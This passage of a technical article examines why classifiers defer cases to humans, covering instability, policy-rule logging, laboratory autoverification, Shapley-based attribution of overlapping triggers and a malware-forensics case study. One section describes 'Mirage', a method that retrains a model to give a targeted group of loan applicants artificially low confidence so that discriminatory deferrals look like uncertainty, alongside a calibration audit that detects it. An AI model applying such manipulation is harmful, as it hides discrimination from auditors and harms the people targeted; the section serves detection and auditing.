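The 0.90 threshold has no special meaning outside this setup. Increasing the runs per case from three to ten cut the errors that the gate let through from seven to one and lowered coverage from 51.7% to 46.3%. At a threshold of 0.85, changing the text-comparison model raised coverage from 62.6% to 73.9% without improving accuracy. On a harder set of published case reports, the best accuracy at any tested threshold was 89.9%, at 32.0% coverage.

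Disagreement can also be a better signal than confidence when there is almost no room for deferral. In *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026) studied defibrillators that must decide whether to shock during chest compressions, which distort the heart signal. They trained three copies of a small network on data in which 50%, 80% or 20% of the examples were rhythms that need a shock. The balanced copy classifies the rhythm first, and then the copy biased toward that result checks it. If even the biased copy gives a different result, the evidence is weak and the rhythm is classed as indeterminate. A defibrillator has no analyst to consult, so the main evaluation counts an indeterminate result as "no shock".

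At the lower of two levels of compression noise, only 1.07% to 1.48% of results were indeterminate. Lim and colleagues compared the disagreement rule with a confidence threshold that left the same number of segments undecided. Averaged over twelve noise conditions, the disagreement rule's error rate on decided segments was 0.249 percentage points lower, or about 25 fewer mistakes per 10,000 decisions. It was lower in all twelve conditions, but these aren't independent confirmations because they used the same 464 people. Each decision ran two of the three networks and took 6.68 milliseconds on a server processor, about as long as one network with as many parameters as all three combined.

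A rule based on a vote of the same three networks did about 0.19 points worse than the confidence threshold. The gain therefore seems to come from checking each answer with a network biased toward that answer. The gain is only weak evidence that disagreement among ordinary retrained copies would work as well.

Measuring instability through small edits to the input has given the least favorable results. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a language model assess written answers to job-interview questions, each in a standard, a conversational and a concise wording. If a separate check found the three wordings equivalent, the system kept its recommendations only when they were the same for all three. In the final test of 216 answers, this requirement led the system to defer 11 more recommendations, ten of which had matched the reference judgment.

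Few of the recommendations in the final test were wrong to begin with. Before the gate, 8 of 195 (4%) disagreed with the reference, compared with 1 of the 11 that the gate deferred. In an earlier validation round, the gate deferred 26 recommendations, of which 11 (42%) had disagreed with the reference, compared with 14% of all recommendations before the gate. If a review counts as a tenth of a mistake, the gate roughly broke even in the final test and was clearly worthwhile in the validation round. Both rounds used synthetic answers and mostly AI-written reference judgments, so they provide little evidence about real applicants.

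The ten unnecessary deferrals came from five groups in which the model recommended advancing the candidate on two wordings and deferred on the third. The unanimity rule then withheld all three. A rule that ignored the undecided wording would have kept all ten recommendations, although Alsayed didn't test one. Edits also need checking. The language model that wrote the answers was told to preserve their meaning, yet the check classed 25 of the 72 groups as not equivalent.

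### Decisions that change when the label list grows

Old decisions can change even when nobody retrains the model or alters the input. Each label's probability is its share of a total over all the labels, so adding a label changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose an alert at the invented bank has a logit of 4 for "harmless" and 2 for "fraud", which gives "harmless" a probability of 0.88. If the bank then adds a label for sanctions breaches, and the alert's logit for it is 3, the probability of "harmless" drops to 0.67. This is below the minimum of 0.80, so the alert goes to an analyst.

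Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, measured a related effect in image classifiers that accept new labels as text and return conformal prediction sets. They calibrated each system with half of its labels, added the other half, and checked whether each old label stayed in or out of the set. Recalibrating after the update, the usual remedy, changed whether at least one old label was in the set for 53% to 90% of new images across eleven settings.

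In five settings, Sharma and Tapadiya kept the old calibration, so only the comparison with other labels changed. Conformal coverage of the old classes (the share of sets that contain the true label) changed by at most 0.01, yet at least one old decision changed on 60% to 67% of images. These percentages would probably be much lower at a bank with three labels, because the image systems had 50 or more old labels and a single change was enough to count. But 8.5% to 34.7% of the old labels that had been in a set dropped out of it, which matters if a label triggers an action. In their example, a shop sends a picture for review whenever "damaged packaging" is in the set.

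Their remedy is to score each label against the list that existed when that label was added. Old decisions then stay fixed, but the sets are larger, averaging 12.15 labels instead of 11.03 on a dataset of food photographs. Mistakes in the old rules also remain.

This kind of change isn't instability deferral as defined here, because neither retraining nor an edited input causes it. Someone reading a monthly count could easily mistake it for a rise in low-confidence deferrals. The invented bank should record the label list's version with every score and rerun a sample of old alerts whenever the list changes.

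### Agreement on a wrong answer

Cooper and colleagues point out that models can be perfectly self-consistent and still all be wrong. Twenty versions of the invented bank's classifier learn from the same records, so none of them can learn a pattern that is missing from those records. Models often disagree more on novel inputs, but they could still all wrongly classify an alert from the new instant-payment service as harmless.

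Some of the medical agent's mistakes were stable across runs. In one published case of high blood calcium, its runs settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the right diagnosis was primary hyperparathyroidism, an overactive gland. Zhang and colleagues attribute such mistakes to settling too early on a familiar explanation. Other stable answers were counted as errors because of the reference labels. In one hospital case, the agent repeatedly gave the diagnosis that the radiology report supported, but the coding system had no code for it and the record listed a different disease.

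High agreement can't replace a check against true labels, so the random samples that analysts review should include alerts on which all versions agree.

### Reducing instability

Black and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles, which always give an answer, removed much but not all of the disagreement between training runs. Voting can't settle cases that split the possible models evenly, so these still need a person or new information.

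More training data should reduce instability when the training set is small. German Credit, with 800 records, was by far the least stable of Black's datasets. But more data doesn't always solve the problem, and Cooper and colleagues' first ensemble still abstained often on New York mortgage data with 244,107 records.

Instability also depends on the model's design, which a team can see only by training each design more than once. Lim and colleagues trained each of their systems on 15 different splits of the data and measured how often it correctly withheld a shock from a normal heart rhythm. In the worst noise condition, that rate had a standard deviation across the splits of 10.3 percentage points for a single wide network and 1.6 points for the three-network system with about the same number of parameters.

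To reduce instability under small edits, the invented bank can remove irrelevant differences before classification, for instance by converting company names and dates to one format. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, makes a training run repeatable but doesn't help with instability, because another seed would still have given some customers the opposite answer.

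## Recording deferrals made by policy rules

When a written policy rule defers an alert, the software can record which rule it applied, so the team doesn't have to estimate the cause as it does when an alert may be ambiguous, novel or unstable. The cause is lost only if nobody records it or someone records the wrong rule.

Every rule needs an identifier, a version number, an owner who can change or withdraw it, and start and end dates for each version. The invented bank could keep these in one register and write only the identifier and version into each alert's record. An alert about a customer in high public office would carry, say, "OFFICE-01, version 3". The register would list the head of compliance as the rule's owner and March 1 as the start date of version 3. The alert's record should also include the fact that triggered the rule, here the customer's office, because that fact may turn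 out to be wrong.

### Six kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Who usually sets it | What else to log | How it differs from a score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of human review | Legislators or a regulator, as the compliance department reads them | The legal provision and the model's answer | A better model doesn't remove it |
| Limit on value or severity | Risk managers | The amount and the limit | It reflects the cost of a mistake, not its probability |
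| Excluded case type | The product's owner or the model's builders | The field and value that matched | It covers a whole category, easy cases included |
| Missing or poor input | The data team | The check that failed | There may be no score, and fetching the record again may fix it |
| Random audit | The audit team | The sampling rate | It says nothing about the case |
| Queue limit | The operations manager | The queue's length and the limit at that moment | It depends on which other cases arrived that day |

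A value limit is the closest of the six to a score threshold. Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 on a very large payment and 1 on an ordinary one, and a referral still costs 0.1. Chow's rule then defers the alert on a very large payment unless the classifier's best answer has at least a 99.9% chance of being right. Few classifiers have scores accurate enough to support that threshold, so a fixed limit on the amount is a reasonable substitute.

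Deferring an excluded case type can look like deferring for novelty, but a person named the excluded category in advance, whereas a novelty gate compares each case with the training data. If the invented bank reserves all instant-payment alerts for analysts because it lacks training data on them, those are still policy deferrals.

Queue limits can add deferrals or remove them. The invented bank might promise its analysts at least 60 alerts a day and, on quiet days, make up the number with the oldest alerts that no other gate stopped. It might also cap the queue, in which case the classifier decides some alerts that a gate would have deferred. The bank should log those alerts too, because they don't appear in any count of deferrals.

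### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 25, 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

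The invented bank could comply in two ways, which look different in a log. A case is a policy deferral if a person must decide before the bank closes the account. If the classifier decides and the customer then asks for a human review, the case is an appeal and still counts toward coverage. A token review may not satisfy the law. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

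Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override an output. It doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 may not cover the invented bank's desk.

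California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, is much closer to a gate. It bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make that decision. A gate built on this ban defers every case the model answers "deny", whatever the score. If a new model answers "deny" more often, policy deferrals will rise even though the rule is the same, so the log should record the model's answer as well as the rule's identifier.

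### How mortgage lenders name the cause

Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from US lenders, runs a program called Desktop Underwriter (DU) that assesses loan applications. Three of its results can lead to manual underwriting, in which a person evaluates the loan. Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) and the company's *Out of Scope Recommendations* define them:

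| Result | Meaning | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Ineligible | The credit risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks an eligibility rule or has a combination of features that Fannie Mae doesn't currently want | Policy rule |
| Refer with Caution | The risk of serious delinquency is too high for a DU loan | The model's own answer |
| Out of Scope | DU can't underwrite this product, mortgage or borrower | Excluded case type |

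DU may return Refer with Caution with high confidence that a loan is risky, although the result is easy to mistake for low confidence. The lender may still look for errors in the credit report or for extenuating circumstances. With Approve/Ineligible, a larger down payment may make the loan eligible. The lender also has to judge whether the reason for ineligibility adds credit risk, so eligibility rules and credit risk aren't entirely separate.

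Each application also gets a findings report with the recommendation, the eligibility result and specific messages. Some messages are only warnings, for instance that a borrower has frozen a credit report. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) notes that these don't affect the recommendation. The invented bank also needs to record warnings separately from the reasons for a deferral, because a warning can appear on an alert without having caused the deferral.

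Even a system this orderly can record the wrong cause. Virginia Housing (2021), a state housing agency, told lenders that DU had been mistakenly returning Out of Scope instead of Approve/Ineligible for one of the agency's loan programs. An Out of Scope result points lenders toward manual underwriting, which that program didn't allow.

The Federal Housing Administration, part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages and scores applications with a statistical model called TOTAL. TOTAL returns Accept or Refer, and according to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, a lender must not accept or deny a loan based only on the model's assessment. HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), a section of its handbook, lists ten conditions that require a lender to downgrade an Accept to manual underwriting. They include a bankruptcy discharge within the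 past two years, a fall of more than 20% in business income, and any document that TOTAL can't evaluate.

An earlier HUD letter describes a downgrade as changing an Accept to a Refer. A database that stores only the final status would therefore mix the model's referrals with those that a rule required. Reviewers can tell them apart in the paper file because the lender must include the certificate showing TOTAL's original result.

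One FHA rule shows why start and end dates belong in the register. Review Rule 14, introduced in 2013, sent loans to manual underwriting if the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debt payments exceeded 43% of income. Both thresholds applied to the borrower's data, not to TOTAL's output. FHA removed the rule in August 2016. FHA (2019) blamed the removal for part of a significant increase in higher-risk loans, and in March 2019 the agency changed TOTAL to send certain high-risk loans to underwriters again.

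The explanation is plausible, but the evidence in the notice is thin. More than 13% of new loans in the first quarter of fiscal 2019 had credit scores below 620, a share nearly 19% higher than the year before. The notice doesn't include the two figures that would have shown what Rule 14 prevented: the number of loans it used to stop, and how often such loans defaulted after its removal.

### How laboratories count what each rule holds

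Clinical laboratories use autoverification, in which software releases a test result if it passes a set of rules and otherwise holds it for a specialist. These systems usually have no classifier, so their logs show what deferrals made only by rules look like.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives such a breakdown for a Beijing hospital. After the researchers adjusted the rules, the system released 77.8% of 17,812 specimens. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* has comparable figures for a blood test that measures average blood sugar over recent months.

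| Reason for holding | Thyroid, share of held specimens | Thyroid, share of all specimens | HbA1c, share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the set range | 70.0% | 15.5% | 0.87% |
| Too different from the patient's last result | 26.0% | 5.8% | 1.09% |
| Instrument or quality-control alert | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.33% |
| Logical rule, such as an implausible combination of results | 0.4% | 0.09% | 14.15% |

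The third column multiplies the second by the 22.2% of specimens that the system held. The two laboratories' figures can't be compared without this conversion, because one set gives shares of held specimens and the other gives shares of all results. Even after the conversion, logical rules hold about 160 times as large a share in one laboratory as in the other, so the label "logical rule" probably covers very different things. A log should therefore identify the individual rule as well as its type. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a Chinese hospital that had 359 rules of six types for 60 tests.

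The thyroid breakdown may also undercount the specimens that the logical rules flagged. In an earlier one-week trial, these rules flagged 1.3% of specimens, roughly 15 times the later share. The published shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each specimen got only one reason. A specimen that broke both a range limit and a logical rule may have been counted only under the range limit, depending on the order of the checks.

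A small change to a rule can greatly change how many results it holds. The HbA1c laboratory tried two versions of its comparison with the patient's previous result. A limit of 8.5% on the relative change held 1.2% of results, and a limit of 0.5 on the absolute change held 4.6%. If the laboratory switched from the first to the second, a log that recorded only "changed too much since last test" would show a nearly fourfold rise in deferrals, even with no change in the patients.

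Rules can also stop many cases for one reason. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a laboratory whose software halts all automatic release if there has been no quality-control result within 24 hours. The same thing would happen at the invented bank if a sanctions list failed to load and 900 alerts went to analysts. Each alert's record should point to that one incident, or the month's records will seem to show 900 separate problems.

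The deferral rate also depends on what is counted. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that a Turkish hospital's system released 71% of test results automatically but only 21% of tubes, presumably because one held test holds up the whole tube. If a tube had five tests and each passed independently 71% of the time, all five would pass only 18% of the time. At the invented bank, the rate would similarly depend on whether alerts or customers were counted. The hospital's system runs all its rules at once and shows the specialist which rule blocked the result.

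### Shadow predictions

For policy deferrals, shadow predictions (the classifier's recorded but unused answers) take very little effort to collect, since the inputs are usually fine and the classifier only has to run. They make it possible to estimate what a rule prevents and what its drawbacks are.

Suppose the invented bank's rule on public officials defers 400 alerts a month. Another gate would have deferred 60 of them anyway, so without the rule the classifier would decide the other 340. Its shadow predictions match the analysts' decisions on 320 of those. With two labels, these 320 alerts don't affect the comparison, because the outcome is the same with or without the rule, even if the classifier and the analyst are both wrong.

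That leaves 20 disagreements. A second reviewer, who doesn't know which answer came from whom, sides with the analyst on 17 and with the classifier on 3. The rule has therefore prevented 17 mistakes and caused 3, a net gain of 14. If an analyst's time on an alert counts as 0.06 of an ordinary mistake, as in the earlier cost example, the 340 reviews count as 20.4 mistakes. The rule is then worth keeping if a mistake about a public official is at least one and a half times as bad as an ordinary one, which the bank may well believe. If the law requires the rule, the bank must keep it whatever the result.

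The comparison works only if analysts decide before they see the shadow prediction. Otherwise some will follow it, and the rule will seem to prevent fewer errors than it does. For rules that rarely fire, the comparison also needs far more than one month of data.

FHA's practice comes close to this. Lenders must score nearly all loans through TOTAL, including some that a rule reserves for a person. Under the 2015 handbook, for example, a loan involving a HUD employee goes through TOTAL before a HUD official gives the final approval. But a lender who downgrades a loan must stop using the automated system, so the automated result on file can go out of date if the borrower's details change.

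Laboratories use the same idea before launch. For about six months, Çinpolat's hospital displayed next to each result whether the system would have released it and, if not, which rule would have stopped it. This validation covered about 1.3 million results, and the laboratory switched on automatic release one test at a time.

Random audits cover the cases that no rule stopped. In a trial of the thyroid system, senior technologists checked 151 of 4,540 released specimens and found none that they would have held, but the 95% Wilson interval for that error rate extends to 2.5%, or about 110 specimens. Audits of held specimens showed that a range limit was the only reason for the hold in 36 of 381 (9.4%). Gao and colleagues concluded that some of their limits were too strict and loosened them.

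### A rule disguised as uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and wears them down with extra requirements, so regulators see fewer outright refusals.

A crude way to hide a policy rule's role in a deferral is to log the reason as "low confidence". If the log also includes the score and the threshold, a reader can tell that the reason is false, because an application that scored 0.97 can't have failed a minimum of 0.80.

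Rabanser and colleagues built a subtler version, called Mirage, which lowers the score itself. They trained a model normally and then trained it further, with a different target for the people in a chosen group. With $K$ labels, the target probability of label $\ell$ when the true label is $y$ is

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{if } \ell=y\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

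With two labels and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the model assigns 0.60 to the right label and 0.40 to the wrong one. It still picks the right label, but its score falls below any ordinary confidence threshold. On a loan dataset, the change targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Accuracy in this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it, so an accuracy audit would have found nothing wrong.

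A calibration audit can find it, because answers that score about 0.60 shouldn't be right 94% of the time. The detection method, Confidential Guardian, runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers, groups the cases into bins by score, and raises an alarm if accuracy and average score differ by more than a set tolerance in any bin. The company uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show the auditor that the scores came from the model it committed to, without revealing the model.

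In the score range that Mirage targeted, the mismatch was 0.114 for the loan model and 0.092 for a model that predicts income, so a tolerance of 0.10 would catch the loan model but could miss the income model. The mismatch was far larger on photographs, at 0.33 and 0.58. A company can also make the manipulation harder to detect by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$, but this leaves more of the targeted people with scores above the threshold.

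The reference set has to include enough of the people affected. The targeted applicants made up 2.16% of the loan data, or about 22 people in a reference set of 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection got worse as they removed such cases. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should collect more cases from it.

Rabanser and colleagues treat an alarm as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of intent, because a model can also be badly calibrated by accident. They tested only neural networks. Computing time is another obstacle for large models. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds per photograph for a model that estimates age from faces, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

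The audit also examines only the model's scores, so it wouldn't detect a hidden rule outside a well-calibrated model, or a novelty gate tuned to stop a particular group. To check for those, an auditor needs a sample of real deferrals and enough access to rerun the gates on them, because a dishonest company can falsify its own log.

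## Assigning a cause when several apply

A log with one field for the reason works only if each deferred alert trips just one gate. At the invented bank, 690 of the 2,000 alerts sent to analysts each month trip two or three gates. Either low confidence or policy rules can look like the main cause of deferral, depending on how the bank counts those 690.

### Running every gate on every alert

The software should run every gate on every alert, even after one has fired. For each gate, it stores the measured value, the threshold, the gate's version, and whether the gate fired, did not fire or could not run. "Could not run" covers cases such as a failed file transfer, where a missing score would otherwise look like a passing one. The gates that fired make up the alert's trigger set. The bank picks a counting method only afterwards, so it can change the method later and apply the new one to old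 alerts.

Suppose instead that the software checks policy rules, novelty, instability and the score, in that order, and stops at the first check that triggers a deferral. It would log 650 novelty deferrals without recording that 370 of those alerts also scored below 0.80.

Skipping a gate that takes a lot of computing time has a similar effect. The instability gate needs 20 models to score each alert. If the bank ran it only on alerts that had passed every other gate, the instability count would fall from 570 to 90 with no change in the alerts. If computing time is short, the bank can run the gate on a random sample of the alerts that other gates have stopped, and estimate the overlap from that.

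The alerts that the classifier decides itself need the same record. Before tightening a threshold, the bank can use their stored values to work out how many more alerts the classifier would defer.

*Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for language-model workflows that need human approval, includes an optional log of this kind. It stores the failed checks, the rules that applied and the resulting decision.

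In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, a run goes to a human reviewer if any of five conditions holds. These include disagreement among the AI judges, low confidence from a judge, and evidence that supports more than one reading of what the agent did. Ambiguous evidence will often make the judges disagree and lower their confidence too, so choosing a single reason to report would be partly arbitrary.

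### The invented bank's trigger sets

This is the full breakdown of the 2,000 deferrals:

| Trigger set | Head office | Branches | Subsidiary | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 280 | 80 | 30 | 390 |
| Novelty only | 20 | 20 | 150 | 190 |
| Instability only | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Policy only | 200 | 400 | 40 | 640 |
| Low confidence + instability | 120 | 40 | 20 | 180 |
| Low confidence + novelty | 10 | 0 | 150 | 160 |
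| Low confidence + policy | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Novelty + instability | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Low confidence + novelty + instability | 0 | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| All deferrals | 700 | 600 | 700 | 2,000 |

The subsidiary accounts for 470 of the 690 alerts with more than one trigger, so the counting method affects its breakdown by cause the most.

### Four ways to count

| Count | Low confidence | Novelty | Instability | Policy | Total |
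|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered at all | 990 | 650 | 570 | 690 | 2,900 |
| Sole cause | 390 | 190 | 90 | 640 | 1,310 |
| First match, in the order policy, novelty, instability, low confidence | 390 | 650 | 270 | 690 | 2,000 |
| First match, in the order low confidence, instability, novelty, policy | 990 | 190 | 180 | 640 | 2,000 |
| Equal shares | 655 | 385 | 295 | 665 | 2,000 |

"Triggered at all" counts the deferred alerts that have a given property. For example, 650 of them are unlike the training data, whether or not they also have other triggers. A team that wants unfamiliar alerts to label should sample from all 650. The total is 2,900 because each alert counts once for every trigger it has.

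The sole-cause count gives the number of deferred alerts that the classifier would decide if the bank removed one gate and kept the others. Removing the novelty gate would release 190 alerts, because other gates would still stop the remaining 460. This prediction assumes that no gate depends on what the others do. If the bank promises its analysts at least 60 alerts a day, removing a gate on a quiet day would pull other alerts into the queue to meet that minimum.

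First-match attribution assigns each alert to the first gate in a fixed order that applies to it, which is useful when each alert has to go to exactly one team. There is a good argument for putting policy rules first, since a low score makes no difference to an alert that a person must decide anyway. The order of the other three gates is harder to justify, and it can change the counts substantially. The number of alerts assigned to low confidence can range from 390, its sole-cause count, if its gate is last, to 990, every alert that triggers it, if its gate is first.

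At the subsidiary, checking policy first attributes 600 deferrals to novelty and 30 to low confidence. Checking low confidence first attributes 150 to novelty and 410 to low confidence. A manager with the first report would probably pay for new labels, and one with the second would look for better features, although both reports describe the same 700 alerts. Any report that uses first-match counts should therefore state the order of the checks next to them.

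Equal shares divide each alert evenly among the gates in its trigger set, so an alert with two triggers adds half to each gate's count, and one with three adds a third. This suits a bank that wants to divide a total, such as the cost of its analysts' time, among the people responsible for each gate. But a gate's count of 655 doesn't correspond to a particular set of 655 alerts, and it can't be used to predict how many alerts changing the gate would release.

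### Why equal shares are the Shapley values

The equal split is based on the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this value as measuring what a player can expect to add to a group that forms at random.

Here the players are the four gates. Let $d_T$ be the number of alerts with trigger set $T$. Any one gate is enough to defer an alert, so a set of gates $S$ defers every alert whose trigger set includes at least one of them:

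$$v(S)=\sum_{T:\,T\cap S\neq\emptyset} d_T$$

The Shapley value of gate $i$ is the average number of alerts it adds when the bank switches the gates on one at a time, over all $4!=24$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{4!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\big]$$

where $B$ is the set of gates already on when gate $i$'s turn comes.

Consider a single alert with trigger set $T$. It goes to an analyst as soon as the first gate in $T$ comes on, and the later ones add nothing. In a random order, each of the $|T|$ gates is equally likely to be first, so each has an average contribution of $1/|T|$. Gates outside $T$ contribute zero. Because $v$ is a sum over alerts, the averages add up as well:

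$$\phi_i=\sum_{T:\,i\in T}\frac{d_T}{|T|}$$

This is the equal-share count. For low confidence, it is 390 + 180/2 + 160/2 + 50/2 + 210/3 = 655.

The proof also shows that a gate's equal share is the average of its first-match counts over all 24 orders, because what the gate adds in each order is its first-match count for that order. Equal shares therefore don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

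*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives a shorter argument for games in which a group succeeds only if it includes every member of a particular set. The shares must add up to the whole, players in the same position must get equal shares, and players who add nothing must get zero. Each member of the set therefore gets an equal share. These three conditions also determine the shares here.

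*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (Shan and Chu, 2026) applies this to road tolls. A driver pays once for a trip over segments that different companies run, and splitting the payment equally among the segments gives each its Shapley value. A group of segments earns the toll only if it includes the whole route, so the toll is earned when the last segment joins. Likewise, if the bank switches off its gates one at a time, the classifier can decide an alert only once the last gate in the trigger set is off, and each gate is equally likely to be last.

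The Shapley values are no longer equal if the gates play different roles in the deferral rule. Suppose the bank deferred an alert only if it was novel and also either low-scoring or unstable. If the properties of an alert with all three are added one at a time, novelty completes the condition in four of the six possible orders, and low confidence and instability in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

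Shan and Chu also allow unequal weights. If the bank gave novelty twice the weight of the other gates, novelty's total would rise from 385 to about 462. First-match attribution is the extreme case, since it assigns the whole alert to the earliest gate. A bank might give novelty more weight if it believed that missing training data caused many of the low scores, but it couldn't check this from the trigger log.

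### Checking the log by switching gates off

Gate ablation means rerunning the same cases with one or more gates off to see which deferrals disappear. A complete log makes the result predictable, because the classifier should decide every alert for which all the triggered gates are off. Turning off low confidence and novelty together should release 740 alerts, 160 more than the sum of their sole-cause counts, because it also releases alerts that tripped both gates and no others. Turning off instability as well should raise the total to 1,310, nearly twice the sum of the three sole-cause counts.

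The difference is largest at the subsidiary. Switching off low confidence alone would release 30 of its 700 alerts, novelty alone 150, and instability alone 10, but switching off all three together would release 660.

Removing a gate is also different from removing what made it fire. Retraining the bank's classifier on the subsidiary's alerts could raise scores, shrink distances and increase agreement among the 20 models at the same time. This could release many of the 210 alerts that trip all three gates, even though turning off the novelty gate alone would release none of them.

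The bank needs to do the rerun as well as the arithmetic, using saved inputs and the same model version. With every gate off, no alerts should be deferred. If 300 still went to analysts, something the trigger log doesn't record would be deferring them.

### When the logged triggers are not the cause

This happened on a much larger scale in a study of computer forensics. In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) built a system that examines snapshots of a Windows computer's memory for signs of malware. It calls each snapshot likely malicious or likely benign, or sends it to an examiner. They tested it on 43 snapshots, 25 labeled as malware and 18 as benign.

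The system has four gates that can override a verdict:

- dropout variance, which fires when a neural network's score varies too much as random units switch off
- ensemble variance, which fires when separately trained copies of the network disagree too much
- low margin, which fires when a model of malware-labeled snapshots and a model of benign-labeled ones give nearly the same score
- disagreement, which fires when the main classifier and this pair of models point in different directions, unless the classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1

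The system logs the whole trigger set whenever it defers a snapshot because of a gate:

| Trigger set | Snapshots |
|---|---|
| Dropout variance + low margin | 28 |
| Dropout variance only | 12 |
| Disagreement + variance + low margin | 1 |
| Low margin only | 1 |
| None | 1 |

Dropout variance was a trigger for at least 40 of the 43 snapshots and the only trigger for 12. Judging from this log alone, the system would decide those 12 if the dropout gate were off, and loosening the gates would seem the obvious way to reduce the examiner's work.

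Chudasama and colleagues then switched every gate off. The system still decided none of the 43 snapshots. It sent 41 to review and labeled the other two "anomalous unknown", meaning that neither of the paired models recognized them. With the gates on, it had sent 42 to review and labeled one "anomalous unknown", so the gates had only moved one snapshot from "anomalous unknown" to review.

### The score behind the deferrals

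The real cause was an earlier step. Before any gate runs, the system combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into one fused score:

$$s=0.35\,p+0.40\,d+0.25\,h$$

Here $p$ is the main classifier's probability of malware, $d$ comes from the difference between the paired models' scores, and $h$ is a risk score from hand-written rules. A score of at least 0.65 means likely malicious and a score below 0.40 means likely benign. Scores in between go to review, and 41 of the 43 snapshots fell in that range.

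Much of this is due to the paired models, which were supposed to give contrasting scores. But their median scores were 0.636 for malware and 0.646 for benign, and the two scores differed by less than 0.05 on 30 snapshots. If two equal scores give $d$ a value of 0.5 and a snapshot has an $h$ of 0.6, those two terms together contribute 0.35. The system would then reach a verdict only if $p$ were below about 0.14 or above about 0.86.

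The low-margin trigger was therefore a useful clue, since the difference between the paired models was too small. But that difference also had the largest weight in the fused score, and switching off the gate did not remove its effect on the score.

The models resembled each other because the benign one had no verified examples to learn from. The rule set flagged all 18 benign-labeled snapshots as suspect, so the benign model learned what a busy Windows computer looks like, and infected computers look like that too. Chudasama and colleagues call this part of the study a contaminated-control experiment. They do not claim that the benign-labeled computers were infected. Legitimate security software may trigger the rules, the copying process may have introduced errors, or some of the computers may have had malware. In any of these cases, the snapshots are a poor reference for what is normal.

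Forcing the system to decide would not have helped. When used by itself with a much narrower review band, the main classifier decided 41 snapshots but agreed with the labels on only 22, little better than chance. Better reference data would address the problem. Chudasama and colleagues propose building computers from known-good software, recording the exact steps used to make each snapshot, and checking the remaining alarms by hand.

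The review band effectively acted as a gate, but the trigger log left it out. If the log had included both the band and the "anomalous unknown" check, the sole-cause count of every uncertainty gate would have been zero. The study is small and uses data from one source, so it can't show how common such omissions are. But the test takes little work, since rerunning 43 snapshots with the gates off was enough to show that the obvious reading of the log was wrong.

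A system can also defer too rarely for a bad reason. Chudasama and colleagues applied the same review band to simpler models on CIC-MalMem-2022, a public set of 58,596 memory records, and only 0.09% fell inside it. One feature, the average number of program libraries loaded per process, separated the two labels almost perfectly. The benign records came from busier computers, so the models had probably learned to recognize how the records were made. An uncertainty gate won't catch this problem, because the models are confident and agree with each other.

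### Blending several causes into one score

Some systems defer a case when a weighted sum of warning signs is high enough, rather than using separate gates. Suppose the invented bank scored each alert from 0 to 1 for novelty, instability and doubt about the answer, weighted these scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and deferred alerts with a total of at least 0.50.

| Alert | Doubt | Novelty | Instability | Total | Outcome |
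|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.52 | Deferred |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 | Deferred |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | Decided |

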